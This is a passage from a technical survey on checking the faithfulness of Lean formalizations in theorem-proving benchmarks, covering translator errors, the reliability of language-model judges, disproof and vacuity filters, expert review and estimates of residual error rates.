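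Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, applied a related idea to the translators. They altered correct steps of mathematical reasoning to make them false, had eight systems translate them, and ran a prover on the results. If the translation of a false claim is provable, the translator has changed the meaning. In one case they changed a 45 to a 51. The Kimina autoformalizer had declared x as a real number when translating the original step, but declared it as a natural number when translating the altered one. An assumption that amounted to 3^x = 5 then had no solution, which made the translation of the false claim vacuously true.

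All four specialised translators often "corrected" false inputs in this way, and those that did best on correct inputs did it most. General-purpose models did it much less. A benchmark builder therefore can't rely on an error in a source problem to produce an unprovable Lean statement, since the translator may have silently removed the error.

Cornish and colleagues point out that a prover cannot detect when a translation has lost the meaning of its source. A translator could turn every true claim into 0 = 0 and every false one into 0 = 1, which would always preserve truth and falsity but lose nearly all of the meaning.

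### How reliable the judges are

Ospanov and colleagues compared an automated judge with human reviewers on Lean translations of miniF2F problems. The judge, which the developers of the Herald translator had used, translates the Lean back and asks a model whether the two texts are equivalent. With up to 128 drafts per problem, Herald correctly translated 97.5% of the test set according to the judge, but 62.7% according to the human reviewers. For the Kimina autoformalizer, the figures were 98.4% and 90.6%. On a harder version of the test set with the original competition wording, the human figure for Kimina fell to 75.4%, while the judge's stayed at 98.4%.

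The large number of drafts probably explains much of this. Suppose a judge accepts only 3% of unfaithful drafts. If its mistakes were independent, it would accept at least one of 128 unfaithful drafts with probability 1 − 0.97¹²⁸, or about 98%. With a single draft per problem, Ospanov and colleagues found that a language-model judge was stricter than humans. It passed 49.6% of Herald's translations and 58.6% of Kimina's, while humans passed 55.3% and 88.1%. So a judge that is too strict on single drafts can still look far too lenient when a translator has many tries. Any pipeline that retries until the judge accepts a draft runs the same risk, including the repair loops described earlier and the loop with the trained critic.

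Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested their six prompts on 92 problems with known labels. GPT-5.2, with extended reasoning, had a *recall* of 0.91, meaning it found 91% of the real errors, and a *precision* of 0.24, meaning only 24% of its alarms were correct. The scoring covers 552 verdicts, one for each problem and error type, so a real error reported under the wrong type counts as a false alarm. The figures imply roughly 80 real errors and 240 false alarms. GPT-5.2's precision was not much higher than the 0.15 or so that a model would get by answering "yes" every time.

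Results varied a good deal by error type. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. All three models used extended reasoning.

| Error type | GPT-5.2 | Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or outdated Mathlib concept | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Missing, extra or incorrect conditions | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Wrong quantifier or index | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
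| Wrong number type or domain | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Mistranslated assumption or goal | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Defect in the source problem | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The models did best on errors where something visible is missing or has the wrong name. They did badly on mistranslated assumptions and goals. This category includes contradictory assumptions and dropped sub-questions, which both make an item easier. But the boundaries between categories are unclear. A model could reasonably report a dropped sub-question as a missing condition, and the scoring would then count two mistakes.

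Zhang and colleagues report much better results for their pair of judges. On 59 translations by Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, the pair's verdict matched the majority of three human reviewers 54 times. LeanScorer, an earlier judge run here on DeepSeek-V3, matched it 45 times. The majority confirmed 44 of the pair's 46 acceptances but only 10 of its 13 rejections. An expert who sampled the GPT-5.2 agent's accepted translations confirmed 67 of 70. Any two human reviewers agreed on only 76% to 91% of the Aristotle translations, so a judge could hardly have scored much higher.

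Judges are weaker on advanced material. Patel, Arias and colleagues (2026) labelled 200 translations of statements and definitions from graduate textbooks in *MathAtlas*. The larger CriticLean model's accuracy fell from 86.4% on CriticLeanBench to 75% on the graduate-level statements, and the smaller model's fell from 84.4% to 56%. GPT-5.2 reached 80%, but its prompt contained examples from MathAtlas, which probably helped.

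More recent models do well as reviewers if they can run Lean. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 access to Lean and the textbooks and had it examine rejected translations. GPT-6.1 Sol then checked its conclusions. On 69 translations with human labels, this review flagged 47 of the 57 that the human majority considered unfaithful and 4 of the 12 that the majority considered faithful. Lean confirmed that two of those four contained errors that the majority had missed.

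### What voting gains

How many flawed items remain after a semantic check depends on the candidates as well as the judge. Suppose that 40% of 1,000 candidates are faithful, and that a judge accepts 90% of the faithful ones and 10% of the unfaithful ones. It accepts 360 of the 400 faithful candidates and 60 of the 600 unfaithful ones. The flawed share of accepted items is then 60/420, or 14%. In general, let p be the faithful share of the candidates, a the share of faithful candidates that the judge accepts, and m the share of unfaithful ones that it accepts. Then

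flawed share of accepted items = (1 − p)m / [(1 − p)m + pa].

With the same judge, about 5% of the accepted statements are flawed if 70% of the candidates are faithful, and 50% are flawed if only 10% of the candidates are faithful. A low share of faithful candidates is realistic for advanced mathematics. In the experiments by Patel and colleagues, the larger CriticLean model rated only 8% of Kimina's compiling statements from graduate textbooks as faithful.

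Suppose two such judges must both accept a candidate. If their mistakes are independent, they accept 400 × 0.9² = 324 faithful candidates and 600 × 0.1² = 6 unfaithful ones, so the flawed share of accepted candidates falls from 14% to 1.8%. But language models learn from similar data and tend to miss similar errors. Suppose instead that 30 of the 600 unfaithful candidates contain an error that no judge notices, and that the judges err independently on all the others, with each judge's overall error rate still 10%.

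| Judges who must all accept | Faithful candidates kept, out of 400 | Flawed share if mistakes are independent | Flawed share with 30 errors that no judge notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360 | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| 2 | 324 | 1.8% | 8.9% |
| 3 | 292 | 0.2% | 9.4% |
| 5 | 236 | under 0.01% | 11.3% |

When judges share blind spots, adding a second one cuts the flawed share by less than half. Further judges raise it again, because they catch almost no additional unfaithful candidates but still reject faithful ones.

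Lin and colleagues provide a rare measurement of how often current judges make the same errors. They gave GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.7 Flash 225 statements for which Lean had accepted two different answers. Both models called 187 of them unfaithful and wrongly accepted 17 as faithful. If the models disagreed on the other 21, each accepted about 28 on average. Two independent judges with that rate would both accept only about 3 of the 225, not 17. When one model wrongly accepted a statement, the other did too about 60% of the time. At that rate, using two judges in the example above would leave a flawed share of about 10%. These 225 statements are not a random sample of translation errors, so the exact figure may not carry over to other benchmarks.

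The results of Zhang and colleagues support this. Across all their experiments, Gemini accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. If about 4% of those 1,309 were unfaithful, as in the expert's sample, then both judges accepted more than 50 unfaithful translations, and Gemini rejected at most 17 others that GPT-5.2 had accepted. On the GPT-5.2 agent's translations, the two judges together seem to have accepted about one in ten unfaithful statements and rejected about one in ten faithful ones, so the pair performed about as well as the single judge in the example. FormalMATH required unanimous approval from older judges, and experts still rejected 28% of the statements that reached them.

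When Lin and colleagues told the two models that Lean had accepted two answers and asked why, both models corrected all 17 of their shared mistakes. This suggests that evidence from Lean may help a judge more than a second opinion from a similar model. But the question strongly hinted at the errors, so the result doesn't show that the models would have found them with a little more effort.

### What strict voting costs

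In the example, two independent judges discard 76 of the 400 faithful candidates, compared with 40 for one judge. Zhang and colleagues describe a real case, in which the translation states that every contractible space is connected and has trivial homotopy groups. Every human reviewer who graded it accepted it, but Gemini gave it a 5, and the pair of judges rejected it.

Wrong rejections matter more as translators improve. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 translate the same 227 textbook statements. GPT-5.2, the only judge, rejected 54 of the translations that compiled. The review by Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol found a translation error in only 4 of the 54. It attributed 32 of the rejections to judge error, 11 to defects in the source statements, and 7 to a mixture of the two. GPT-5.2 gave two essentially identical translations grades of 10 and 2. Opus 5.5 was partly reviewing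 its own translations, and the review had missed about one in six errors on the human-labelled set. But for nine pairs of translations that GPT-5.2 had graded differently, Lean proofs showed that the two statements were equivalent.

A simple calculation accounts for the pattern. Let e be the unfaithful share of a translator's compiling statements, m the share of unfaithful statements that the judge accepts, and f the share of faithful statements that it rejects. The share of rejections that are correct is

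e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f].

If m and f are both 10%, 79% of rejections are correct when 30% of the statements are unfaithful, but only 8% are correct when 1% are unfaithful. So if the translator becomes very good and the judge's error rates stay the same, most of the statements the judge rejects are faithful. This need not ruin a benchmark if there are plenty of candidates, because the share of unfaithful statements is still lower among the accepted ones than it was before filtering.

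Requiring unanimous approval removes a larger share of statements from some sources than from others. In FormalMATH, the judges unanimously approved about 30% of the statements from high-school competitions, but under 5% of those from HARDMath, a set of advanced applied problems. Worse translations may explain part of the difference, and disagreement among the judges may explain the rest. Either way, requiring unanimity tilts a benchmark towards problems that are easy for language models to translate and judge.

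## Trying to disprove statements and to find empty or trivial ones

A language model that compares a Lean statement with its source can miss that the statement is false. A prover can sometimes show this without the source by proving the statement's negation. Benchmark builders use provers and simpler proof tools for three tests. A *disproof filter* looks for a proof of the negation. A vacuity test looks for a contradiction among the assumptions. A triviality test runs simple automation on the statement and flags it if a proof comes too easily.

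### Why vacuous statements pass a disproof filter

Most benchmark statements have the form "for every x, if H(x) then C(x)", where H stands for the assumptions and C for the conclusion. To disprove such a statement, a prover must show that

there is an x with H(x) and not C(x).

To show that it is vacuous, a prover must show that

for every x, H(x) leads to a contradiction.

If no x satisfies a statement's hypotheses H, the statement has no counterexample, so even a perfect prover cannot prove its negation. The statement itself is provable, because anything follows from contradictory assumptions. A disproof filter therefore lets every vacuous statement through.

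*DeepSeek-Prover* (Xin, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a translation model. The statement assumes that tan θ = 2√3 and that z² = −1, z³ = −1 and z⁶ = 1 for every complex number z, and the goal is to prove θ = 5π/3. Setting z = 1 gives 1 = −1, a contradiction from which the goal can be proved, even though the tangent of 5π/3 is actually −√3. Without the assumption about z, the statement would be false, and any angle with tangent 2√3 would disprove it.

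The table shows which proofs exist for each kind of statement, though a prover may fail to find them.

| Kind of statement | Proof of the statement | Proof of the negation | Contradiction from the assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Exists | None | None |
| Weakened | Exists | None | None |
| False | None | Exists | None |
| Vacuous | Exists | None | Exists |

Disproof filters and vacuity tests give the same results for weakened statements as for sound ones, so neither can detect the weakening. A triviality test can sometimes detect it.

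### A false statement about a Pell equation

Ammanamanchi and colleagues print a ProverBench problem with errors in both the source and the translation. The source gives the general integer solution of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy as

x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x.

To check this, substitute y = u + 2x. The left side of the equation becomes 5x² + 4ux + u² − 1 and the right side becomes 8x² + 4ux, so

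u² − 3x² = 1.

This is a Pell equation, and the correct formula for its solutions is u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. The source swapped u and x. For n = 1, the correct formula gives u = 2, x = 1 and y = 4, and both sides of the original equation equal 16. The source's formula gives x = 2, u = 1 and y = 5, and the two sides are 28 and 40.

The Lean version adds two more errors. It declares x, y and u as integers and n as a natural number, assumes only that x² + y² − 1 = 4xy, and gives x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ as the goal. Nothing connects u to y − 2x, and the goal has to hold for every n instead of for some n. The values x = 0, y = 1, u = 0 and n = 0 refute it, because they make the assumption 0 = 0 and the goal 0 = 1.

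A statement refuted by one counterexample may have several errors. If an editor only swaps u and x back, the same four values still refute it. Adding the assumption u = y − 2x makes u equal 1 here, so the statement holds for n = 0 but fails for n = 1, where it becomes 1 = 2 + √3. If the editor then changes "every n" to "some n", the statement still fails for the solution x = 0, y = −1, because u = −1 and no power of 2 + √3 is negative. A true version would conclude that u + x√3 equals (2 + √3)ⁿ or its negative for some integer n, which may itself be negative. Because a repaired statement can still be false, it makes sense to run the disproof filter again after each repair.

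### Searching for a disproof

For FormalMATH, Yu and colleagues constructed each statement's negation with logical rewriting rules, such as turning "not (A and B)" into "not A or not B". They then had existing provers, such as DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, try to prove the negation, and discarded the statement if Lean accepted a proof. In their example, the statement claims that the numbers above 1 with a certain property are exactly 6, 9 and 15. The disproof assumes this claim and derives a contradiction by checking a finite number of cases for n = 7. Since 7 is not on the list, it must have the property, at least as the Lean version defines it.

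This filter removed 1.6% of the statements, but not all the false ones. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found 55 counterexamples in the released benchmark with a much simpler tool, which tries small values, such as the integers from −10 to 10, and has Lean evaluate the statement. The prover had presumably missed them. The simpler tool works only if Lean can settle the statement by calculation. The goal of the Pell problem is an equation between real numbers, so refuting it takes a proof, though a short one.

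In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) numerically test formulas about special functions, such as the gamma function. Their program translates both sides of a Lean identity into functions from a numerical library and compares their values at sample points. It can miss a formula that fails only at isolated points. They combined this check with two reviews by language models and a vacuity test, and tested the combination on 471 labelled statements. Of the 105 statements that passed every check, 5 were wrong, compared with 28 of the 178 that GPT-5.5 accepted on its own. However, the combination rejected 45% of the correct statements, while GPT-5.5 rejected only 18%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the numerical check.

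Benchmark builders can easily negate a statement incorrectly. If they negate only the conclusion, they get "for every x, if H(x) then not C(x)", which is much stronger than saying that a counterexample exists. For example, "n² > n for every natural number n" is false because it fails at 0 and 1. But "n² ≤ n for every natural number n" is also false, so a prover that tried only these two statements would prove neither. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find counterexamples and use the correct negation in *Learning to Disprove*. In the acknowledgements, they thank a reader for pointing out an error in how they had formulated it.

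Xin and colleagues searched for a proof of each statement and of its negation at the same time, and stopped as soon as either search succeeded. They were producing training data, not a benchmark, and wanted to save computing time because at least 20% of their statements were incorrect even after quality filtering. In their notation, the negated statement keeps the original assumptions and negates only the conclusion. Taken literally, this means that a vacuous statement and its negation can both be proved, so whether the statement counts as proved or disproved depends on which search finishes first.

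### Finding contradictory assumptions

Xin and colleagues filtered out vacuous statements in a separate step they call hypothesis rejection. They replaced each statement's conclusion with `False`, Lean's name for a proposition that has no proof, and had their prover try to prove the modified statement. If it succeeded, they discarded the original. For the statement about tan θ, the proof is a single line that sets z = 1.

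Ammanamanchi and colleagues built a checker that does the same with two standard tactics instead of a language model. It detects a conflict such as x < 0 and x > 0, but it can miss a contradiction that takes several steps of reasoning.

Mei and Douglas test for vacuity after a prover has found a proof. They replace the goal with a meaningless placeholder and compile the proof again. If it still compiles, the proof never depended on the goal, most likely because the assumptions contradict each other. They added this test after a language model judged the back-translation of a formula about Fresnel integrals to be faithful, but a review of the proof showed that two of the assumptions, about the completeness and the ordering of a list of zeros, could not both hold. The test would also flag the short proof of the vacuous CombiBench problem. But it examines only one proof, so it misses a contradiction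 if the prover reaches the conclusion without using it.

The two-answer check by Lin and colleagues can also expose contradictory assumptions, because such assumptions make every answer provable. In some of the flagged cases, the same proof worked for two different answers.

If a prover finds no contradiction, the assumptions may still conflict. To rule this out, someone has to construct an object that satisfies all of them. This is easy for many competition problems. For instance, a = b = c = 1 satisfies the assumptions of the triangle problem from the 1983 IMO. In research mathematics, it can be a project of its own. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) presents a geometry result with a Lean formalization and warns that the formal definitions could be empty. Constructing certain known examples, the Wolf spaces, in Lean would rule this out, but the formalization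 doesn't yet contain them. The paper ranks this task above formally proving more of the published results that the theorem relies on.

### Discarding statements that are too easy

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MathlibLemma*, had GPT-5.1 read 109 Mathlib files and propose useful facts that the library lacks. This produced 4,317 statements that compiled. As a rough test for trivial or redundant statements, they ran `aesop`, a general proof-search tactic, and removed the 289 statements that it solved immediately, leaving 4,028. Mei and Douglas similarly check whether basic simplification closes a goal, which can happen if a definition makes the statement true by construction.

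An easy statement isn't necessarily flawed, though. One miniF2F problem defines a ∗ b as aᵇ + bᵃ and asks for a proof that 2 ∗ 6 = 100. A simplified version drops the operation and states only that 2⁶ + 6² = 100, which an arithmetic tactic can prove at once. The faithful version needs only a substitution before the same arithmetic, so a filter strict enough to remove the simplified version could easily remove the faithful one too.

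Removing easy statements also changes what the benchmark measures. In MathlibLemma, `aesop` solved 4.1% of the statements from foundational areas but 10.8% of those from abstract areas such as category theory, so the filter shifted the mix of topics. The filter probably lowered scores too. The best single model, GPT-5.1 with a low reasoning setting, proved 19.4% of the remaining 4,028 statements, or about 781. If it could also have proved all 289 removed statements, its unfiltered score would have been (781 + 289)/4,317, or about 25%.

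The bias grows with the strength of the tool. If a builder discards every problem that one prover can solve, that prover scores close to zero on what is left, and similar provers' scores probably drop too. False statements all stay in, since no prover can prove them. Rereading a statement that has an unexpectedly easy proof is safer than deleting it.

### When a prover finds neither proof

In FaithformBench, Cornish and colleagues had DeepSeek-Prover-V2 attempt to prove both the translated statement and its negation. They recorded the statement as proved, refuted, or, if neither attempt succeeded, inconclusive. A vacuous statement counts as proved. Their estimate of unfaithful translations counts only errors the prover confirms and translations that fail outright, so a weak prover can make the estimate too low but not too high.

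A disproof filter is similarly one-sided. If Lean accepts a disproof, the statement is false as written. If the result is inconclusive, the statement may be true but hard to prove, or false with a counterexample that the prover missed. In MathlibLemma, experts with access to Mathlib, search tools and AI assistance tried to prove 138 statements that no model had proved. They proved 107, so most of these failures were due to weak provers. The most common fault among the other 31 was a missing assumption, such as that a function is integrable or a set is non-empty.

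Occasionally a statement can be neither proved nor disproved. *AuXSpec* (2026) covers program specifications in which a logical condition on a program's output must agree with an executable version of the same condition. Attempts to prove this agreement exposed errors in 31 problems, about 1% of the total. Counterexamples disproved the statements in 26 of them. In the other 5, neither a proof nor a disproof was possible because the executable version used floating-point arithmetic, which Lean treats as a black box. Small changes fixed all 31 problems, and the corrected statements were then proved.

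How much a disproof filter catches depends heavily on the prover. Li and colleagues collected 3,000 translations of FormalMATH problems that they describe as unprovable, and counted how many each model could refute.

| Model | Refuted with one attempt | Refuted with nine attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27 | 102 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 69 | 186 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 63 | 201 |
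| Model trained to find counterexamples | 174 | 313 |

Even the specially trained model refuted only about 10% of the statements. Li and colleagues acknowledge inaccuracies in the set, so some may have no counterexample. All of these models are also well behind current ones, so a builder today should be able to refute more.

To train their model, Li and colleagues took provable theorems, deleted an assumption from each, and had the model look for counterexamples to the resulting statements. Any such counterexample must violate the deleted assumption, since otherwise the original theorem would apply to it. A counterexample can therefore point to the missing assumption, as it would for the CombiBench problem about 997 points.

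Suppose that a share q of the statements entering a disproof filter is false, and that the prover refutes a share d of the false ones. After filtering, the false share is

q(1 − d) / (1 − qd).

If 20% of statements are false before filtering, the false share falls to 18% when the filter catches 10% of the false ones, to 11% when it catches 50%, and to 2% when it catches 90%. A builder can't work out the catch rate from the number of discarded statements alone. A filter that discards 1.6% of the statements it tests could be catching 80% of the false ones if 2% were false to begin with, or 10% if 16% were. The builder could estimate the rate by running the same prover on statements already known to be false.

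### Erdős problem 124

A successful proof sometimes exposes a flaw in the statement it proves. In November 2025 Aristotle, Harmonic's theorem-proving system, proved a Lean version of problem 124 from a website that collects the mathematician Paul Erdős's open problems. The problem is about writing large integers as sums of powers of several fixed numbers. Aristotle found the proof within hours, and it was surprisingly short.

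Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao explaining that Erdős had left out a key condition. Without it, the problem follows from a known result, Brown's criterion. Under this criterion, if an increasing list of positive integers starts with 1 and no number in it exceeds the sum of all the earlier ones by more than 1, then every positive integer is a sum of distinct numbers from the list. The powers of two are one such list.

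Ammanamanchi and colleagues call the case a misformalization. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the website, gives a different account in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a forum thread that Nguyễn (2025) started. According to Bloom, the Lean version correctly expresses a problem that Erdős posed in two collections in 1997. A 1996 paper by Erdős and three coauthors had asked a harder version, which Aristotle's proof does not appear to address. Bloom speculates that Erdős may have had the harder version in mind in 1997 and written it down wrongly. He adds that the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument either, which is weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it.

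If Bloom is right, a semantic check against the 1997 wording would have correctly passed the Lean statement. A disproof filter and a vacuity test would also have passed it, because the statement is true and its assumptions can hold. It took a capable prover to show that the problem was much easier than its reputation suggested. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that AI work on other Erdős problems has also exposed ordinary translation errors. Problem 56 lacked an assumption, and problem 480 required m ≠ 0 instead of n ≠ 0.

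In the same thread, Joseph Myers suggests running an AI system on every statement in formal-conjectures, a collection of conjectures written in Lean, and repeating this as systems improve. The results would list misformalized statements alongside the successes and failures. Myers also points out that when a statement as written is much easier to prove or disprove than intended, an editor can reword it to block the easy argument and keep the original idea.

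## Expert review and the errors that remain after it

Many benchmark builders have people review the statements that pass the automated filters. A reviewer compares the assumptions and conclusions of the Lean statement with those of the source problem, looks up unfamiliar Mathlib definitions, and tries edge cases such as zero or the empty set.

*Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) divides this comparison into three questions. Does each formal statement have the same meaning as its source sentence? Does every key claim in the source have a counterpart in the Lean? Can the annotator trace every symbol to the source, its context or a library definition? A translation counts as correct only if all three answers are yes. The second question is meant to catch omissions, which are easy to overlook when reading the Lean line by line. Annotators also saw a reference translation to help them understand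 the problem, and in one part of the study they could answer "unsure" and give a reason.

### Choosing reviewers and a procedure

Reviewers need to know both Lean and the mathematics, but not always equally well. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper on the collection of conjectures mentioned earlier, separates errors in translating a clear source from errors that occur because the source is wrong or leaves a convention unstated. Translation errors are the easiest kind for a Lean expert from another field to fix, and they made up at least 83% of the 291 errors that contributors had fixed. Their share of all errors may be lower, because errors that take specialist knowledge to fix are probably also harder to notice.

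Research papers need more specialist knowledge. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, wrote Lean versions of the main results of 50 recent papers. The papers sometimes didn't state that a function was measurable, or which of several notions of "solution" to a differential equation was intended. When the meaning was unclear, the team asked the papers' authors.

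A second reader can work independently or check the first reader's work. *ReForm* (2025), which introduced a translation model, had two annotators judge each statement separately and a senior annotator settle disagreements. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026), one expert marked which parts of the source correspond to which parts of the Lean code, and another reviewed and refined the result. The marked passages in the final version overlapped 93.5% with those in the first. The overlap may be high because the first version was good, or because the second expert was reluctant to change a colleague's work. Independent readings avoid this ambiguity but take more time.

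Reviewers can also rewrite a faulty statement instead of rejecting it, which keeps hard-to-translate problems in the benchmark. *Discover and Prove* (2026) describes manually re-examining existing benchmark statements under a single written convention, because a statement's style can affect how often provers succeed. The convention forbids giving the prover an answer that a human contestant would have to find. Someone else needs to check a rewritten statement, because its writer may read the intended meaning into it.

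Finally, a builder must decide whether to show reviewers the results of the model checks. A reviewer who knows that a statement passed several of these checks may read it less carefully. Withholding the results avoids this, but it also hides specific objections that could help the reviewer find an error. One compromise is to collect the reviewer's own verdict first and show the objections afterwards.

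### The cost of reviewing FormalMATH

Yu and colleagues recruited 12 reviewers at the level of International Mathematical Olympiad medallists. The review took 22 days and cost $6.89 per statement. The reviewers kept 5,560 statements, or 72.09% of those they read, so they must have read about 7,700. That is 29 per person per day, or about 16 minutes per statement in an eight-hour day. If $6.89 was the price of reading one statement, the whole review cost about $53,000, or $9.56 per statement kept. Reviewing statements is far less work than writing them by hand, which took the CombiBench team more than three hours for almost every IMO-level problem.

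Yu and colleagues classify 83.3% of their pipeline's errors as errors in the conditions. One of their examples shows how hard this classification can be. Points A, B, C and D lie on a circle in that order, with AB/BC = DA/CD, AC = 3 and BD = BC = 4, and the task is to prove that AD = 3/2. The Lean version omits the order of the points, which Yu and colleagues call a critical omission.

But the order of the points follows from the other assumptions. By Ptolemy's theorem, the product of the diagonals of a quadrilateral on a circle equals the sum of the products of its opposite sides, so one of AB·CD, BC·DA and AC·BD must be the sum of the other two. The ratio condition makes AB·CD equal to BC·DA, and AC·BD is 12, not zero, so only AC·BD can be the sum. AC and BD are therefore the diagonals, as the stated order requires. The Lean statement is true and equivalent to the source, although a reviewer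 who compares the texts literally would reject it.

### Why MSC-180's reviewers found so many more errors

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) report a much worse result for *MSC-180*, their benchmark of 180 textbook propositions, three from each of 60 areas of mathematics. They found that over 90% of the machine-written Lean was semantically incomplete, so they rewrote all 180 statements by hand. At least two evaluators then reviewed each statement in three rounds.

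This doesn't mean that MSC-180's reviewers were stricter than FormalMATH's, who rejected 28%, because the two groups judged different material. FormalMATH's reviewers saw only statements that several language models had unanimously approved and that a disproof filter had failed to refute. MSC-180 had no disproof filter and used only one model, DeepSeek-V2, which answered one yes-or-no question about each statement. Over 90% of FormalMATH's problems come from high-school competitions, while most of MSC-180's are at graduate level. Li and colleagues also chose propositions to represent each field, not at random.

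A lenient judge and a weak translator could easily produce the 90% figure. DeepSeek-V2 accepted 44% of the statements that compiled. If only 5% of those statements were faithful, and the model accepted 90% of the faithful ones and 42% of the others, it would accept 44% overall, and about 90% of the accepted statements would be flawed.

### Errors that reviewers missed

Ammanamanchi and colleagues later ran their static checkers on the 5,560 released FormalMATH statements and certified 141 issues, including the 55 counterexamples mentioned earlier. FormalMATH-Lite, a selection of 425 of these problems, has 6 certified issues. The 141 issues affect at most 2.5% of the statements, but the checkers miss most kinds of error, so the true share of flawed statements could be much higher.

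FormalMATH's reviewers also approved the problems described earlier about the sets M and N and about divisor sums. Both errors come from Lean's conventions for natural numbers, and skill in competition mathematics does little to help reviewers spot such errors.

Lean experts also miss errors. Browning and colleagues, who had prior experience with Lean, spent ten months writing their 50 statements and reviewed each one in depth. They then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol audit the files, prompting the models to test special cases and look for unexpectedly simple proofs or disproofs. From the models' findings, the team confirmed mistakes in its versions of 11 of the 50 papers, or 22%.

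For another 7 papers, the audit found that the published theorem lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. One theorem bounds a positive quantity by an expression with the factor log ℓ, but does not exclude ℓ = 1, where the logarithm is zero. The team fixed all these problems before release, and nobody has reported another mistranslation since. By October 2, 2026, provers had proved 40 of the 50 results. Those 40 formal statements are therefore true, but they could still be weakened or vacuous.

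Browning and colleagues also report that, by the same date, contributors to the formal-conjectures collection had merged 511 fixes for mistranslations. The collection then had 3,604 statements, and some may have needed more than one fix.

### Error rates in human-written benchmarks

Annotators for ReForm examined all 859 statements in miniF2F and ProofNet, which people had written by hand. They found semantic errors in 16.4% of those in miniF2F and 38.5% of those in ProofNet. One ProofNet exercise is to show that a root of x⁵ + √2x³ + √5x² + √7x + √11 is algebraic of degree at most 80. The Lean version has 11 instead of √11 and requires a degree below 80.

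In other audits, Ospanov and colleagues found errors in about 40% of miniF2F's formal statements, and Poiroux and colleagues found the 118 faulty ProofNet entries described earlier, which are 32% of that benchmark. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (Poiroux et al., 2024) describes three rounds of review. In each round, the team read every statement, searched for counterexamples and contradictory assumptions, and ran a prover, then read its proofs to see whether any relied on a flaw they had missed.

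The audits may have used different versions of the benchmarks, and they used different standards. For example, the ReForm annotators counted a miniF2F statement as wrong if it revealed an answer that the source did not.

Zhao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Fyan*, measured how much the standard matters. They rechecked 300 of the ReForm labels, 150 "correct" and 150 "incorrect". Claude Opus 5.5 classified each statement without seeing its label, and the researchers confirmed the final class. Their strict standard required the Lean to match the source except for differences a reader could resolve at a glance. The 150 statements labelled "correct" divided as follows.

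| Relation to the source | Statements |
|---|---|
| Same, apart from obvious conversions | 94 |
| Equivalent, but only by an argument | 36 |
| Dependent on an unstated reading or assumption | 12 |
| Not equivalent | 8 |

One of the 8 is about two permutations σ and τ that move no element in common and whose product is the identity. The Lean version requires exactly one of them to move each element. Since τ is the inverse of σ, both move the same elements, so the assumptions contradict each other and the statement is vacuous. The ReForm procedure, which uses two independent annotators and a senior one, had still labelled it correct.

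Other disagreements are harder to settle. One exercise is to prove that normal operators on complex inner-product spaces always have square roots. The Lean version adds the assumption that the space is finite-dimensional. The ReForm annotators accepted this version because the textbook assumes finite dimension throughout. Zhao and colleagues rejected it because the exercise itself doesn't mention the assumption.

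By the original labels, 26% of the 859 statements have errors. If the sample is representative, counting the non-equivalent statements as well raises the figure to about 30%, and applying the strict standard raises it to about 54%. Zhao and colleagues had some incentive to favor a strict standard, because their own checker was less accurate than a plain language-model judge on the original labels (81% against 88%) but more accurate on the new ones (81% against 75%).

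### How often reviewers agree

In *FormalAlign* (2024), Lean experts judged 80 pairs of miniF2F problems and formal statements whose correct labels the researchers thought they knew. The experts' individual scores were 84%, 78% and 78%. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.49. Kappa compares the observed agreement P with the agreement E expected by chance:

κ = (P − E) / (1 − E).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With two possible verdicts, the agreement expected by chance, E, is at least 0.5, so a kappa of 0.49 means that two experts agreed on at least 74% of the pairs. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have agreed on only about 67%. So the experts tended to disagree with the labels on the same pairs. Those pairs may have been difficult, or some of the labels may have been wrong, since miniF2F itself contains errors.

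Kappa can be low even when reviewers agree as often as in other studies. Four Lean experts in *Process-Driven Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2024) had a kappa of only 0.37 when they judged translations from Lean into ordinary language. They approved 72% of the translations, so they would have agreed about 60% of the time by chance. On average, two experts agreed about 75% of the time, which is about as often as in FormalAlign.

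*FormalTCS* (2026), a benchmark in theoretical computer science, reports higher agreement. Experts agreed 86% of the time on a paper's core claims, 90% on theorems in ordinary language and 93% on formal proofs. These raw percentages include agreement by chance. Even perfect agreement would not prove that the labels are right, because all the reviewers could miss the same Lean convention.

### Estimating the residual error rate

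The *residual error rate* is the share of flawed items among those that passed every stage. A builder can estimate it by having new reviewers closely examine a random sample of released items, using a standard fixed in advance. If they find 15 flawed items in a sample of 300, the estimated rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 8%.

A sample with no flawed items doesn't show that the rate is zero. If the true rate is r, the chance of finding no flawed items in a sample of n is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest rate that leaves at least a 5% chance of this result is

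r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is roughly 3/n. To bring this upper limit down to 1%, reviewers would have to examine 299 items and find no faults.

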